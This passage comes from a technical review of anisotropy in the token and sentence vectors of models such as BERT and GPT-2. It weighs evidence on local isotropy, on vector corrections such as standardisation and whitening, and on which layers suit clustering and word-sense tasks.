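Mickus and Attieh also say their argument explains Ait-Saada and Nadif's results, which they describe as showing that high anisotropy produces good clusters. That overstates the earlier paper, which found no correlation between anisotropy and cluster quality. In that paper, whitened PCA produced the most isotropic vectors and still improved the clusters.

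Coskun and colleagues provide better support, from current models answering multiple-choice questions. They ran k-means with four clusters on the vectors of each prompt's last token, just before and just after the layer where IsoScore drops. They compared the clusters with the correct answers using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index jumped from 0.16 to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.08–0.31 to 0.39–0.78 in the other four models. In cases like this, with four answers, good clusters and a high IsoScore conflict. The silhouettes after the drop were only 0.07 to 0.27, even where k-means recovered the answers well.

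### Are the vectors isotropic within each cluster?

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) offered another way to reconcile anisotropy with the success of models such as BERT. The paper found isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the vectors, and argued that isotropy exists within these structures. On this view, called local isotropy, the space as a whole looks like a narrow cone, but the vectors in each cluster spread out evenly around its centre.

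The evidence for local isotropy depends heavily on the measure. Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity after subtracting each cluster's mean. But subtracting the mean from almost any group of vectors, even a random selection, brings their mean cosine close to zero, so this result was almost guaranteed.

Rajaee and Pilehvar repeated the analysis with the partition ratio, which is 1 when vectors are perfectly isotropic. They divided the last-layer token vectors of each model into *k* clusters with k-means, subtracted each cluster's mean from its vectors and measured the ratio again.

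| Clusters | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No centring | $5.0 \times 10^{-174}$ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| 1 | $2.5 \times 10^{-220}$ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 | $9.4 \times 10^{-66}$ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 6 | $1.4 \times 10^{-41}$ | 0.125 | 0.453 |
| 9 | $1.2 \times 10^{-41}$ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 | $4.1 \times 10^{-47}$ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

They concluded that BERT and RoBERTa become almost isotropic within clusters but GPT-2 does not, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. They attributed the disagreement to the use of cosine similarity. That explanation is probably right, because GPT-2's centred vectors lie along a line.

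The row for one cluster shows the effect of subtracting the overall mean. This raises the ratio about 200-fold for BERT and more than 5,000-fold for RoBERTa, so the common offset accounts for much of the anisotropy this measure detects in both models. For GPT-2, it makes the ratio even smaller. This can happen if a few long vectors point away from all the others, because centring then moves them further from the origin.

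The improvement with more clusters is weak evidence of local isotropy, even for BERT and RoBERTa. For normally distributed vectors with zero mean, the partition ratio is

$$I = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min}}{2}\Big)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances in any direction. The ratio depends on the difference between them, so it approaches 1 whenever both are small. Points along a perfect line with a variance of 0.01 would score 0.995. Dividing any cloud into more pieces and centring each one shrinks the variances, so the ratio would tend to rise even if the cloud had no clusters.

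#### How different is GPT-2?

GPT-2's tiny ratios partly reflect the length of its vectors. Rajaee and Pilehvar report that occurrences of the same verb with the same tense and meaning are about 49 units apart in GPT-2, 13 in BERT and 6 in RoBERTa. If we scaled BERT's vectors up to match GPT-2's, their variances would grow about 13-fold, and the formula would lower BERT's ratio for nine clusters from 0.131 to about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, still far above GPT-2's $1.2 \times 10^{-41}$. This is a rough estimate, since the distances come from different text, but it suggests that GPT-2's clusters are more stretched than BERT's even after adjusting for scale.

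Rudman and colleagues report scores that support the same conclusion. They repeated the set-up of Cai and colleagues with tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's vectors effectively use only about one dimension according to IsoScore, which doesn't depend on vector length. Cai and colleagues had also concluded from cosines that lower layers are more isotropic than higher ones, but IsoScore didn't decrease significantly with depth. These scores describe whole layers, though, not centred clusters. Computing IsoScore inside each cluster would settle the dispute better than either older measure.

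Rajaee and Pilehvar's own repair method is also hard to reconcile with isotropic clusters. It removes each cluster's strongest directions separately, because these differ between clusters. An isotropic cluster would have no strongest directions to remove.

#### Does forcing isotropy help?

In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) suggested local isotropy as a possible reason why making a whole model more isotropic might not help. They tested three ways of increasing isotropy while training BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on a standard set of language tasks. Only two of 100 results were significantly better than without the change, about as many as expected by chance. In English-to-Romanian translation, one method raised their isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered the translation score from 26.2 to 22.9.

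None of these tasks was clustering, and the isotropy scores describe the output matrix, not the hidden vectors. The experiments show that higher isotropy doesn't reliably make a model more useful, but they don't explain why. *[Re] A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, a reproduction of Rajaee and Pilehvar's method, came to a similar conclusion. The method consistently raised isotropy more than removing the same directions from all vectors, but it performed better on some tests of meaning and worse on others.

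### Sentence vectors from invoices

*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) tests this question on business text. It computes one vector for each of 2,168 invoices from seven clients of a British accountancy firm, and compares SBERT, a small model trained to represent whole sentences, with DeBERTa, a larger model that produces token vectors. For DeBERTa, the invoice vector is either the average of all token vectors or the vector of the marker that opens the text.

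The short version of each invoice contained only the vendor, date and price, and the full version added the items bought. Each set of vectors was clustered using k-means with up to 60 clusters, using the number that gave the highest silhouette score.

| Vectors | Text | Mean cosine | Directions holding 80% of variance | Chosen clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | Short | 0.365 | 42 | 54 |
| SBERT | Full | 0.282 | 61 | 59 |
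| DeBERTa, average | Short | 0.973 | 13 | 52 |
| DeBERTa, average | Full | 0.933 | 7 | 2 |
| DeBERTa, opening marker | Short | 0.999 | 10 | 52 |
| DeBERTa, opening marker | Full | 0.992 | 1 | 2 |

Within DeBERTa, adding the items lowered the mean cosine, yet the best number of clusters fell from 52 to 2. This suggests that near-perfect similarity was not the problem. The variance had become concentrated in fewer directions, and for the opening marker a single direction held at least 80% of it. That direction mostly reflected vector length, so k-means separated long vectors from short ones. Spherical k-means ignores length and might have done better.

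The 52 clusters weren't necessarily good, since a high silhouette shows only that clusters are distinct. For SBERT, Ceccherini and colleagues also compared the clusters with vendors and accounting categories. NMI was above 0.8 for vendors but only 0.5 to 0.6 for categories. NMI isn't corrected for chance, and with hundreds of vendors and nearly 60 clusters, even random clusters would score well above zero. Still, the clusters probably matched vendors more closely than categories, so someone looking for types of expense would often have found suppliers instead.

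The paper also reports that the sentence vectors are locally isotropic, because their cosines fell to nearly zero after the researchers subtracted each cluster's mean. Subtracting the mean of each accounting category had the same effect, and the researchers concluded that both ways of grouping the invoices reveal the cause of the anisotropy. But subtracting group means would bring the cosines near zero for almost any grouping, so these results don't support local isotropy or identify a cause.

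### Documents, sentences and tokens

A high mean cosine between document or sentence vectors is a poor reason to expect bad clusters. Uneven variance is more informative, but it can either help or hurt clustering. In Coskun and colleagues' experiment, the dominant directions separated the answers, which were the groups of interest. In DeBERTa's invoice vectors, the dominant direction reflected length, which wasn't useful for clustering.

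Neither result carries over directly to token vectors, because averaging changes the geometry. Suppose that a document vector is the average of *n* token vectors of equal length, that the tokens have a mean cosine of *c*, and that their deviations from the common offset are independent. The cosine between two document vectors is then about

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/n}$$

With *c* = 0.2 and 75 tokens, the average invoice length, this is 0.95. DeBERTa's very high cosines could therefore come from token vectors that are only moderately anisotropic.

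Averaging a document's token vectors also makes it easier to cluster documents by theme. Differences due to position, punctuation or grammar largely cancel, while a theme shared by many tokens remains. Token clustering has no such averaging, so a layer can give good document clusters but poor token clusters.

The same kind of unwanted variation appears even among occurrences of a single word. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that in BERT, two occurrences of a verb were on average 14.2 units apart if they shared a tense but not a meaning, and 14.9 if they shared a meaning but not a tense. The difference is small, but verbs may therefore cluster more by tense than by meaning. Most of the clusters they examined also contained punctuation, which Thompson and Mimno had removed.

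Few studies directly test how isotropy affects token clusters. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024), a study of how physicists use words, suggests that two BERT models for physics may do better than others partly because their token vectors are more isotropic, which helps separate clusters. In one of them, Astro-HEP-BERT, the average cosine fell by about 0.1 after the first round of further training on specialist text. But that training also taught the model how physicists use the words, which could improve the clusters by itself.

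## Can centring, standardising or whitening make a layer usable?

Standardising or whitening the vectors of GPT-2's last layer makes their cosine similarities match human ratings of word similarity much better, while subtracting the mean hardly helps. The layer therefore still contains information about word meaning. Researchers have barely tested whether its tokens also form good clusters after these transformations.

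### Six ways to correct the vectors

Centring subtracts the layer's mean vector $\mu$ from every token's vector:

$$x' = x - \mu$$

Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$x'_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath designed for static embeddings, centres the vectors and then removes their *k* leading principal components, the directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ along which they vary most:

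$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(u_i \cdot (x-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

Mu and Viswanath suggested removing about one direction per 100 dimensions, which means seven for vectors with 768 coordinates.

Whitening rescales all the principal directions instead of removing a few. If the columns of *U* are these directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them, then

$$x' = U(\Lambda + \varepsilon I)^{-1/2}\,U^\top (x - \mu)$$

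Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) notes that many matrices whiten the same data. These matrices differ only by a rotation, so they give the same cosines and distances, and the choice between them doesn't affect k-means.

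Rank-based similarity needs no statistics from the layer. It replaces each coordinate with its rank among the 768 coordinates of the same vector, subtracts the average rank and takes the cosine, which gives Spearman's rank correlation between two vectors. A coordinate that is the largest in every vector adds only 0.004 to each similarity, whether its value is 10 or 1,000.

Rajaee and Pilehvar first divide the tokens into clusters with k-means, then apply all-but-the-top separately in each cluster *c*, using that cluster's own mean and leading directions:

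$$x' = (x-\mu_c) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(u_{c,i} \cdot (x-\mu_c)\big)\,u_{c,i}$$

| Correction | Effect on a common offset | Effect on a rogue dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Removes it | Removes its mean but leaves its variance |
| Standardisation | Removes it | Gives it the same variance as every other coordinate |
| All-but-the-top | Removes it | Deletes it if it is among the leading directions |
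| Whitening | Removes it | Gives it the same variance as every other direction |
| Ranks | Leaves any part that is spread over many coordinates | Limits its influence |
| Removal within clusters | Removes it, along with the differences between cluster means | Deletes it in clusters where it is a leading direction |

The last method is a poor preparation for clustering the same tokens. If k-means first separates two themes, subtracting each cluster's mean centres both themes on the origin, so the next round can no longer separate them by position.

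The other methods also have risks. In the earlier example with points at (10, ±1, ±5), where centring didn't help, removing the leading direction deletes the irrelevant third coordinate and separates the themes perfectly. But if the theme had been in the third coordinate, which has the largest variance, the same step would have deleted it.

Standardisation and whitening have different effects when a theme influences many coordinates. Suppose ten coordinates are all 1 for one theme and all −1 for the other, and one irrelevant coordinate is 5 or −5. With two clusters, k-means splits on the irrelevant coordinate, because its variance of 25 exceeds the theme's total of 10. Standardisation lowers the irrelevant coordinate's variance to 1 and leaves the theme's total at 10, so k-means separates the themes. Whitening treats the ten coordinates as a single direction and lowers its variance to 1 as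 well, so k-means no longer favours the split by theme.

### Which corrections improve word similarity?

Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring, standardisation, all-but-the-top and ranks on every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used 4,577 word pairs whose similarity people had rated, drawn from four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the pairs' cosine similarities and the human ratings, then averaged the four correlations.

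Standardisation worked best and improved every layer except BERT's early ones. Using ranks helped in every layer of all four models, though often less than standardisation. All-but-the-top, with seven directions removed, usually helped, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still matched the ratings poorly. Removing only one direction worked better for RoBERTa, but removing more or fewer directions did not significantly improve GPT-2's last layer. Centring helped most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

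Centring failed there because one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance, which subtracting a mean doesn't change. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, while the other 767 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate makes up 94% of the average squared length of the vectors. Centring brings the mean cosine close to zero, but the coordinate still makes up 77% of the squared length, so it still determines which vectors look alike. Standardising lowers its share to 0.13%.

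The tested words include no punctuation, and averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels most effects of position. The rogue coordinates in GPT-2's last layer still spoiled these similarities, so they must vary between ordinary words too. This supports the idea that they also harmed Thompson and Mimno's clusters, which contained no full stops.

All-but-the-top removes the seven leading directions, which should include the most variable coordinates, so high variance doesn't explain why it failed. Part of the problem may be the formula in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021), which has $x$ instead of $x - \mu$ inside the sum. A rogue coordinate with a mean of 100 then becomes $(x - 100) - x = -100$ in every token, so the variance disappears but a common offset returns. Such an offset mostly preserves the ranking of pairs, though,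 so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

All-but-the-top fails for GPT-2 in some tests, but not all. When Rajaee and Pilehvar compared sentences by the average of their token vectors, it raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark from 0.25 to 0.56. They used the benchmark's development data to choose how many directions to remove.

#### Evidence from whitening and sentence tasks

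Ono and colleagues ran a similar test of whitening on last-layer vectors, averaging each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings before and after whitening.

| Model | Words, WordSim-353 | Words, SimLex-999 | Sentences, STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
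| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |

In GPT-2's original vectors, pleasant words were more closely associated with the names of weapons than with the names of musical instruments. Whitening also reversed this implausible result.

Sajjad and colleagues trained a network to rate how similar two sentences were, using word vectors from each layer as input. With GPT-2's layer 12, the correlation with human ratings was 0.274 for the original vectors, 0.470 after all-but-the-top and 0.802 after standardisation. Across GPT-2's layers, the correlation ranged from 0.252 to 0.790 before any correction and from 0.802 to 0.824 after standardisation. The network can learn to ignore unhelpful coordinates once their scale no longer disrupts training. K-means cannot learn to ignore coordinates, so this result is less relevant to clustering than the word-similarity tests.

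Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that the last layers preserve lexical meaning but a few coordinates hide it. Good evidence supports this. In their study, the corrected last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, and the other two studies also found large gains in GPT-2's last layer.

### When a correction amplifies noise

On word similarity and analogies, Sajjad and colleagues found that standardisation made the last two layers of RoBERTa worse, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel found an improvement. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that standardisation amplifies noise in these layers because their variance is very low. Low variance alone can't be the cause, because dividing every coordinate by the same small standard deviation changes no cosine. Standardisation does harm only if some coordinates vary much less than others and contain mostly noise, because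 it then gives them the same weight as the rest.

The two studies may also have computed the means and standard deviations from different samples, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a coordinate is about 50 for full stops, which make up 5% of tokens, and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for words. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 11. Dividing by 11 shrinks the differences between words in that coordinate to less than a tenth, so it barely affects the distances between them. If we remove the full stops first, the coordinate keeps its normal weight. Anyone who filters tokens before clustering should therefore compute the statistics after filtering.

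Whitening can amplify noise much more than standardising, because it enlarges every weak direction, including those that combine many coordinates. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) found that the 16 strongest directions in GPT-2's last-layer vectors held 98% of the variance and the 256 weakest held less than 0.1%. Full whitening would reduce the share of the 16 strongest to about 2% and raise that of the 256 weakest to a third. Korun therefore kept only the 256 strongest directions, which held 99.7% of the variance.

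The weak directions may carry some signal. Korun found that the weakest 256 separated ambiguous prompts from nonsensical ones better than the full whitened vectors did. But that test used only 15 prompts of each type, and another result in the study disappeared when Korun doubled the number of prompts.

### When is cosine the best measure?

Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. The table gives average rank correlations with the labels, grouping models by whether a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance.

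| Models | Cosine | Best other measure | Cosine after removing ten leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with evenly spread variance | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.588 |
| Nine with concentrated variance | 0.324 | 0.379 | 0.417 |

If the variance is evenly spread, cosine is as good as the other measures. If it is concentrated, rank correlation outperforms cosine by 0.053 on average, and Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) outperforms it by 0.028. Both limit the influence of a single large coordinate. But correcting the vectors and keeping cosine helped more than changing the measure.

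The gain from switching measures had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate (0.91 without GPT-2) and 0.69 with the mean cosine. In the nine models with concentrated variance, the leading directions caused most of the other measures' advantage. Parupudi found that removing the ten leading directions reduced that advantage by 87%, while removing ten random directions reduced it by only 10%.

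GPT-2's mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences comes from the offset their vectors share, not from the single coordinate that held 41% of the variance. Parupudi instead attributes the failure of cosine to one dominant direction that makes nearly all pairs look alike. The concentrated variance probably does more harm than the offset, because straight-line distance, which an offset can't affect, scored slightly worse than cosine on the nine models.

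These results concern sentences, and Parupudi didn't test standardisation. They suggest that ordinary k-means wouldn't solve the problem, because the same coordinates also dominate distances.

### When the leading directions contain the useful information

The drop from 0.602 to 0.588 in Parupudi's well-spread models shows that leading directions can contain useful information. The effect is much larger in fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular task. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* applied the corrections to BERT and RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on sentence similarity. All-but-the-top removed 12 directions, and the cluster-based method removed 12 in each of 27 clusters. The table gives STS Benchmark scores, where higher is better.

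| Model | Uncorrected | Centring | All-but-the-top | Removal within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 54.1 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 74.0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa, original | 34.0 | 37.7 | 66.0 | 73.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 61.0 |

Removing directions greatly improved the original models but harmed the fine-tuned ones. In fine-tuned BERT, even removing the 700 weakest of the 768 directions left a score of 82.9, so the other 68 contained nearly all the information the task required. Centring harmed neither group of models, but its gains were small.

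### Changing the training instead

Researchers have also tried to make models more isotropic during training. Ding and colleagues tested three such methods, which they call isotropy calibration. The first, cosine regularisation, adds a penalty for similar output vectors. If $\hat w_i$ is the output vector of word *i* rescaled to length 1, *V* is the number of words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, then

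$$R = \frac{\lambda}{V^2}\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j$$

This is essentially $\lambda$ times the mean cosine of the output vectors, so it discourages a common offset but doesn't require the variance to be even.

The second method, spectrum control, pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly declining curve. These values measure how far the matrix extends along each of its main directions. The third method trains a reversible network that maps the model's vectors to a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

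These methods almost never improved the results significantly. Spectrum control made the output matrix the most isotropic and harmed performance the most. On a test of grammatical acceptability, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT each gave the same answer to every question. In German-to-English translation, the score fell from 22.8 to 16.3. The reversible network did little harm, but it made each round of language-understanding training take about four times as long.

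Rudman and Eickhoff tested the opposite approach. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term based on IsoScore\* to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

In Rudman and Eickhoff's training method, I-STAR, a positive $\lambda$ makes the vectors more isotropic and a negative one makes them less isotropic. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and DistilBERT on nine tasks, and the best values of $\lambda$ were negative. Lowering isotropy improved 21 of the 27 results, but the median gain was only 0.3 points. I-STAR also has several settings that ordinary training doesn't have, and choosing the best of them could produce small gains by itself.

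They also tried cosine regularisation on the last layer's hidden vectors. It shifted the vectors' mean, mostly in one coordinate, but left IsoScore\* below 0.01 in a test on movie reviews, as expected of a penalty on the mean cosine.

Neither study is strong evidence against correcting vectors before clustering. Most of the tasks require choosing between two or three answers, which favours a few dominant directions. Training also changes what the model represents, while standardisation only rescales existing coordinates.

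### Do the corrections improve token clusters?

No published study seems to compare clusters of the same tokens with and without these corrections. For whole texts rather than tokens, whitening improved document clusters in Ait-Saada and Nadif's experiments, and *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (2026) reports that a simple correction helps distance-based methods find unusual texts.

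Korun comes closest to a direct test. He generated text with GPT-2 from 40 prompts, whitened about 2,400 last-layer token vectors and divided them into 40 clusters with k-means. He then measured the cosine between each token of new text and the nearest cluster centre, which was about 0.993 in the original vectors but only 0.17 to 0.18 after whitening. The nearest of 40 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.135 with a typical vector, so most new tokens fitted the whitened clusters only slightly better than chance. Korun didn't compare the quality of clusters with and without whitening.

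Rajaee and Pilehvar measured distances between occurrences of the same verb, which provide indirect evidence about word senses. BERT slightly tended to group verbs by tense rather than by meaning, and removing the dominant directions within each cluster reversed this. Afterwards, occurrences that shared only a meaning were 10.3 units apart, compared with 10.5 for those that shared only a tense. The reversal may occur because different tenses fall into different clusters, so subtracting each cluster's mean removes the difference in tense. If different themes fell into different clusters, the method would also remove the differences between themes.

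A correction that improves word-similarity scores may still leave individual tokens hard to cluster, because the word-similarity tests use vectors averaged over many occurrences of each word. Suppose an irrelevant coordinate varies between occurrences of a word with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging 200 independent occurrences reduces the standard deviation to about 0.35, so the coordinate barely affects the test. K-means on individual tokens is still affected by the full variation.

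Better word similarity may also not help someone looking for themes. If a correction made word identity dominate the vectors, k-means could produce more of the tiny, single-word clusters that Thompson and Mimno found in RoBERTa.

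## Which layers can be used for which analysis?

The best layer depends on the analysis, and mean cosine is a poor guide to choosing one. Layer 11 of BERT has the model's highest mean cosine, yet it is the best layer for telling apart the senses of a word. The table lists the layers that did best in published tests of the 12-layer models.

| Purpose | Best layers |
|---|---|
| Finding themes in a collection | BERT 10–12, GPT-2 10 and 11 |
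| Comparing words with one uncorrected vector each | BERT 1 and 2 |
| Comparing words with several vectors each | BERT 8–10 for similar words, 12 for related words |
| Choosing between the senses of a given word | BERT 11, RoBERTa 10 |
| Choosing between all senses of all words | BERT 5–7, RoBERTa 4 |
| Grouping words by grammar | 8–10 in most models |

The recommendation for themes is based on Thompson and Mimno's experiment, which covered only layers 10 to 12, so lower layers might work as well or better.

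### One vector per word

Some analyses need a single vector for each word type, and for this Ethayarajh used the first principal component of the word's contextual vectors. The table gives his scores on three tests, next to Timkey and van Schijndel's mean cosines for the same layers. SimLex-999 and WS353 contain word pairs that people rated, and BLESS tests how well the vectors sort words into categories.

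| Layer | Mean cosine | SimLex-999 | WS353 | BLESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.154 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.365 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.224 | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.365 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.221 | 0.319 | 0.370 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.626 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.220 |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.612 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.245 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 0.126 | 0.165 | 0.270 |
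| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.225 |

On SimLex-999, BERT scores 0.315 at layer 1 and 0.233 at layer 12, while GPT-2 scores 0.174 and 0.140 at the same layers. Ethayarajh does not report scores for layers 3 to 10 because they fall between those of layers 2 and 11. He suggests that lower layers do better because their vectors depend less on context, so one vector can represent all of a word's occurrences fairly well.

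Mean cosine fits BERT's scores on the ratings tests about equally well, but it doesn't fit GPT-2's. GPT-2's layer 12 has a far higher mean cosine than layer 11 but still scores slightly better on SimLex-999. On BLESS, the test closest to clustering, BERT's layers hardly differ and GPT-2 scores best at layer 11.

These scores are useful only for comparing layers with each other. On MEN, a set of 3,000 rated word pairs, the static GloVe vectors score 0.216 in Ethayarajh's table but 0.801 in the later *When is a bishop not like a rook?* (Chronis and Erk, 2020). A likely reason is that Ethayarajh's sentences contain too few of the test words. That would lower every score, including GloVe's if he limited it to the same vocabulary. The advantage of the low layers may also depend on using uncorrected vectors, because Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, last layers matched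 human ratings about as well as middle layers.

### Several vectors per word

To keep a word's different uses apart, Chronis and Erk clustered the occurrences of one word at a time. They took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus and ran k-means on BERT's vectors in each layer, with 1 to 10 clusters. The cluster centres $\pi_1(w), \dots, \pi_K(w)$ then served as the word's vectors, and the similarity of two words was that of their closest centres:

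$$\text{MaxSim}(w, w') = \max_{j,k}\,\cos\big(\pi_j(w), \pi_k(w')\big)$$

"Bishop" can therefore match "rook" through its use in chess and "rabbi" through its use in religion. The table gives the best result for each test, as a rank correlation with human ratings. Chronis and Erk number the layers from 0 to 11, so the layer numbers here are one higher than theirs.

| Test | What people rated | Best layer | Clusters | Correlation |
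|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | Similarity | 9 | 5 | 0.608 |
| SimVerb-3500 | Similarity | 8 | 7 | 0.531 |
| WordSim-353, similarity part | Similarity | 10 | 8 | 0.826 |
| MEN | Relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.793 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | Relatedness | 12 | 7 | 0.665 |
| YP-130 | Relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.715 |

Similar words, like "rug" and "carpet", can replace each other in a sentence, while related words, like "car" and "gasoline", tend to occur together. A theme consists largely of related words, so these results fit Thompson and Mimno's finding that BERT's layer 12 was slightly ahead when there were many clusters. Mean cosine doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of test, because Timkey and van Schijndel's estimates for layers 9 and 12 are almost the same (0.380 and 0.370), though they may come from a different copy of BERT.

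Clustering helped mainly in the upper layers. On MEN, it made little difference in layers 1 and 2, lowered the scores in layers 3 to 8, and raised them considerably from layer 9 upwards.

The peak scores are somewhat inflated, because Chronis and Erk chose the layer and the number of clusters using the test results. The number of clusters matters little, though, since pooling the centres from all runs with up to nine clusters gave 0.605 on SimLex-999 at layer 8. Their comparison with Ethayarajh's vectors on MEN (0.781 against 0.200) is unfair, because GloVe also scores low in his table.

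K-means may be a poor choice for finding rare senses. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which groups occurrences of different words into shared concepts, notes that k-means assumes roughly round clusters of similar size. Suppose 95 of 100 sentences use "bank" for a financial institution and five use it for a riverside. If the two groups' centres are a distance *D* apart, separating the five reduces the squared distances by 4.75*D*². If the financial uses have standard deviation *σ* along their most variable direction, cutting them in half reduces the squared distances by about 60*σ*². K-means with two clusters will therefore split the financial sense unless the river sense is more than about 3.6 standard deviations away. The paper also tests hierarchical clustering with a distance threshold, which makes no assumption about shape and doesn't fix the number of clusters.

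### Word senses with labelled examples

In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021) tested every layer of 14 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT families. They used SemCor, a text collection in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. They averaged the vectors of each sense's examples, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense whose average had the highest cosine similarity to that occurrence's vector.

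The test has two versions. In disambiguation, the candidates are only the senses of the given word, while in matching they are all of the roughly 33,000 senses in SemCor. The table gives F1 scores, roughly the percentage of correct choices, for individual layers of the 12-layer models and for the sum of the last four layers, which is commonly used.

| Model | Disambiguation, best layer | Disambiguation, layers 9–12 | Matching, best layer | Matching, layers 9–12 |
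|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 72.5 (layer 11) | 71.6 | 61.2 (layer 7) | 59.2 |
| BERT, uncased | 73.0 (layer 11) | 71.9 | 63.1 (layer 5) | 58.6 |
| RoBERTa | 72.9 (layer 10) | 72.5 | 64.2 (layer 4) | 61.6 |
| XLNet | 70.9 (layer 10) | 66.6 | 61.2 (layer 4) | 34.7 |
| ALBERT | 68.9 (layer 8) | 68.3 | 61.8 (layer 5) | 60.0 |

The last layer was not the best in any of the 14 models. Matching works better in lower layers because it depends on information about the word itself, which these layers preserve. Disambiguation depends less on this information because the word is already known.

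BERT succeeds at layer 11 even though a single coordinate dominates cosine similarity there. If that coordinate mainly separates punctuation from words, it has little effect when all the candidates are senses of one word. The labelled examples also fix the centres in advance. K-means has no labels, so it can find the senses only if they account for much of the variation.

Loureiro and colleagues also combined all layers, giving each layer *l* a weight that depends on its score $s_l$ in the test above:

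$$w_l = \frac{\exp(s_l/t)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(s_{l'}/t)}$$

The setting *t* determines how much more weight the best layers get than the others. At 0.005, the value recommended for disambiguation, a layer that scores one percentage point below the best gets 14% of the best layer's weight. At 0.1, the value chosen for matching, it gets 90%, so the result is close to a plain average of all layers.

On separate test data, this weighting beat the usual choices of layers in disambiguation for 11 of the 14 models. The gains were small for disambiguation and larger for matching. Cased BERT's disambiguation score rose from 72.1 with the last layer to 72.8 with the weighting, and its matching score rose from 53.1 to 57.7.

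The weights multiply the original vectors, so a layer with long vectors has more influence than its weight alone would give it. Loureiro and colleagues didn't test GPT-2, where vector length probably changes a lot between layers. For such a model, rescaling each layer's vectors to a common length before applying the weights would be safer.

### Concepts inside a model

Researchers also cluster token vectors to learn which categories a model distinguishes. Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. compared the layers, using software to match the clusters with known categories.

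At layer 0, many clusters grouped words that shared a sequence of letters, because the models build rare words from pieces. Clusters matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories best in layers 8 to 10. BERT kept most of these groups in its last layers, while XLNet and multilingual BERT lost many of them. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared mainly in BERT's last layers and made up 35 of the 1,000 clusters in layer 12. Such clusters are useful for studying the model but not for finding themes.

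Clusters from the lowest layers matched WordNet categories most often, but this doesn't make those layers the best for studying meaning. Sajjad and colleagues point out that WordNet categories ignore context, as layer 0 does. Their data had ten occurrences of each word and about 250 tokens per cluster. If all ten occurrences stay together, a cluster contains only about 25 word types, which can easily fit one category. Higher layers separate the occurrences by context, so each cluster includes more word types and is less likely to match a category.

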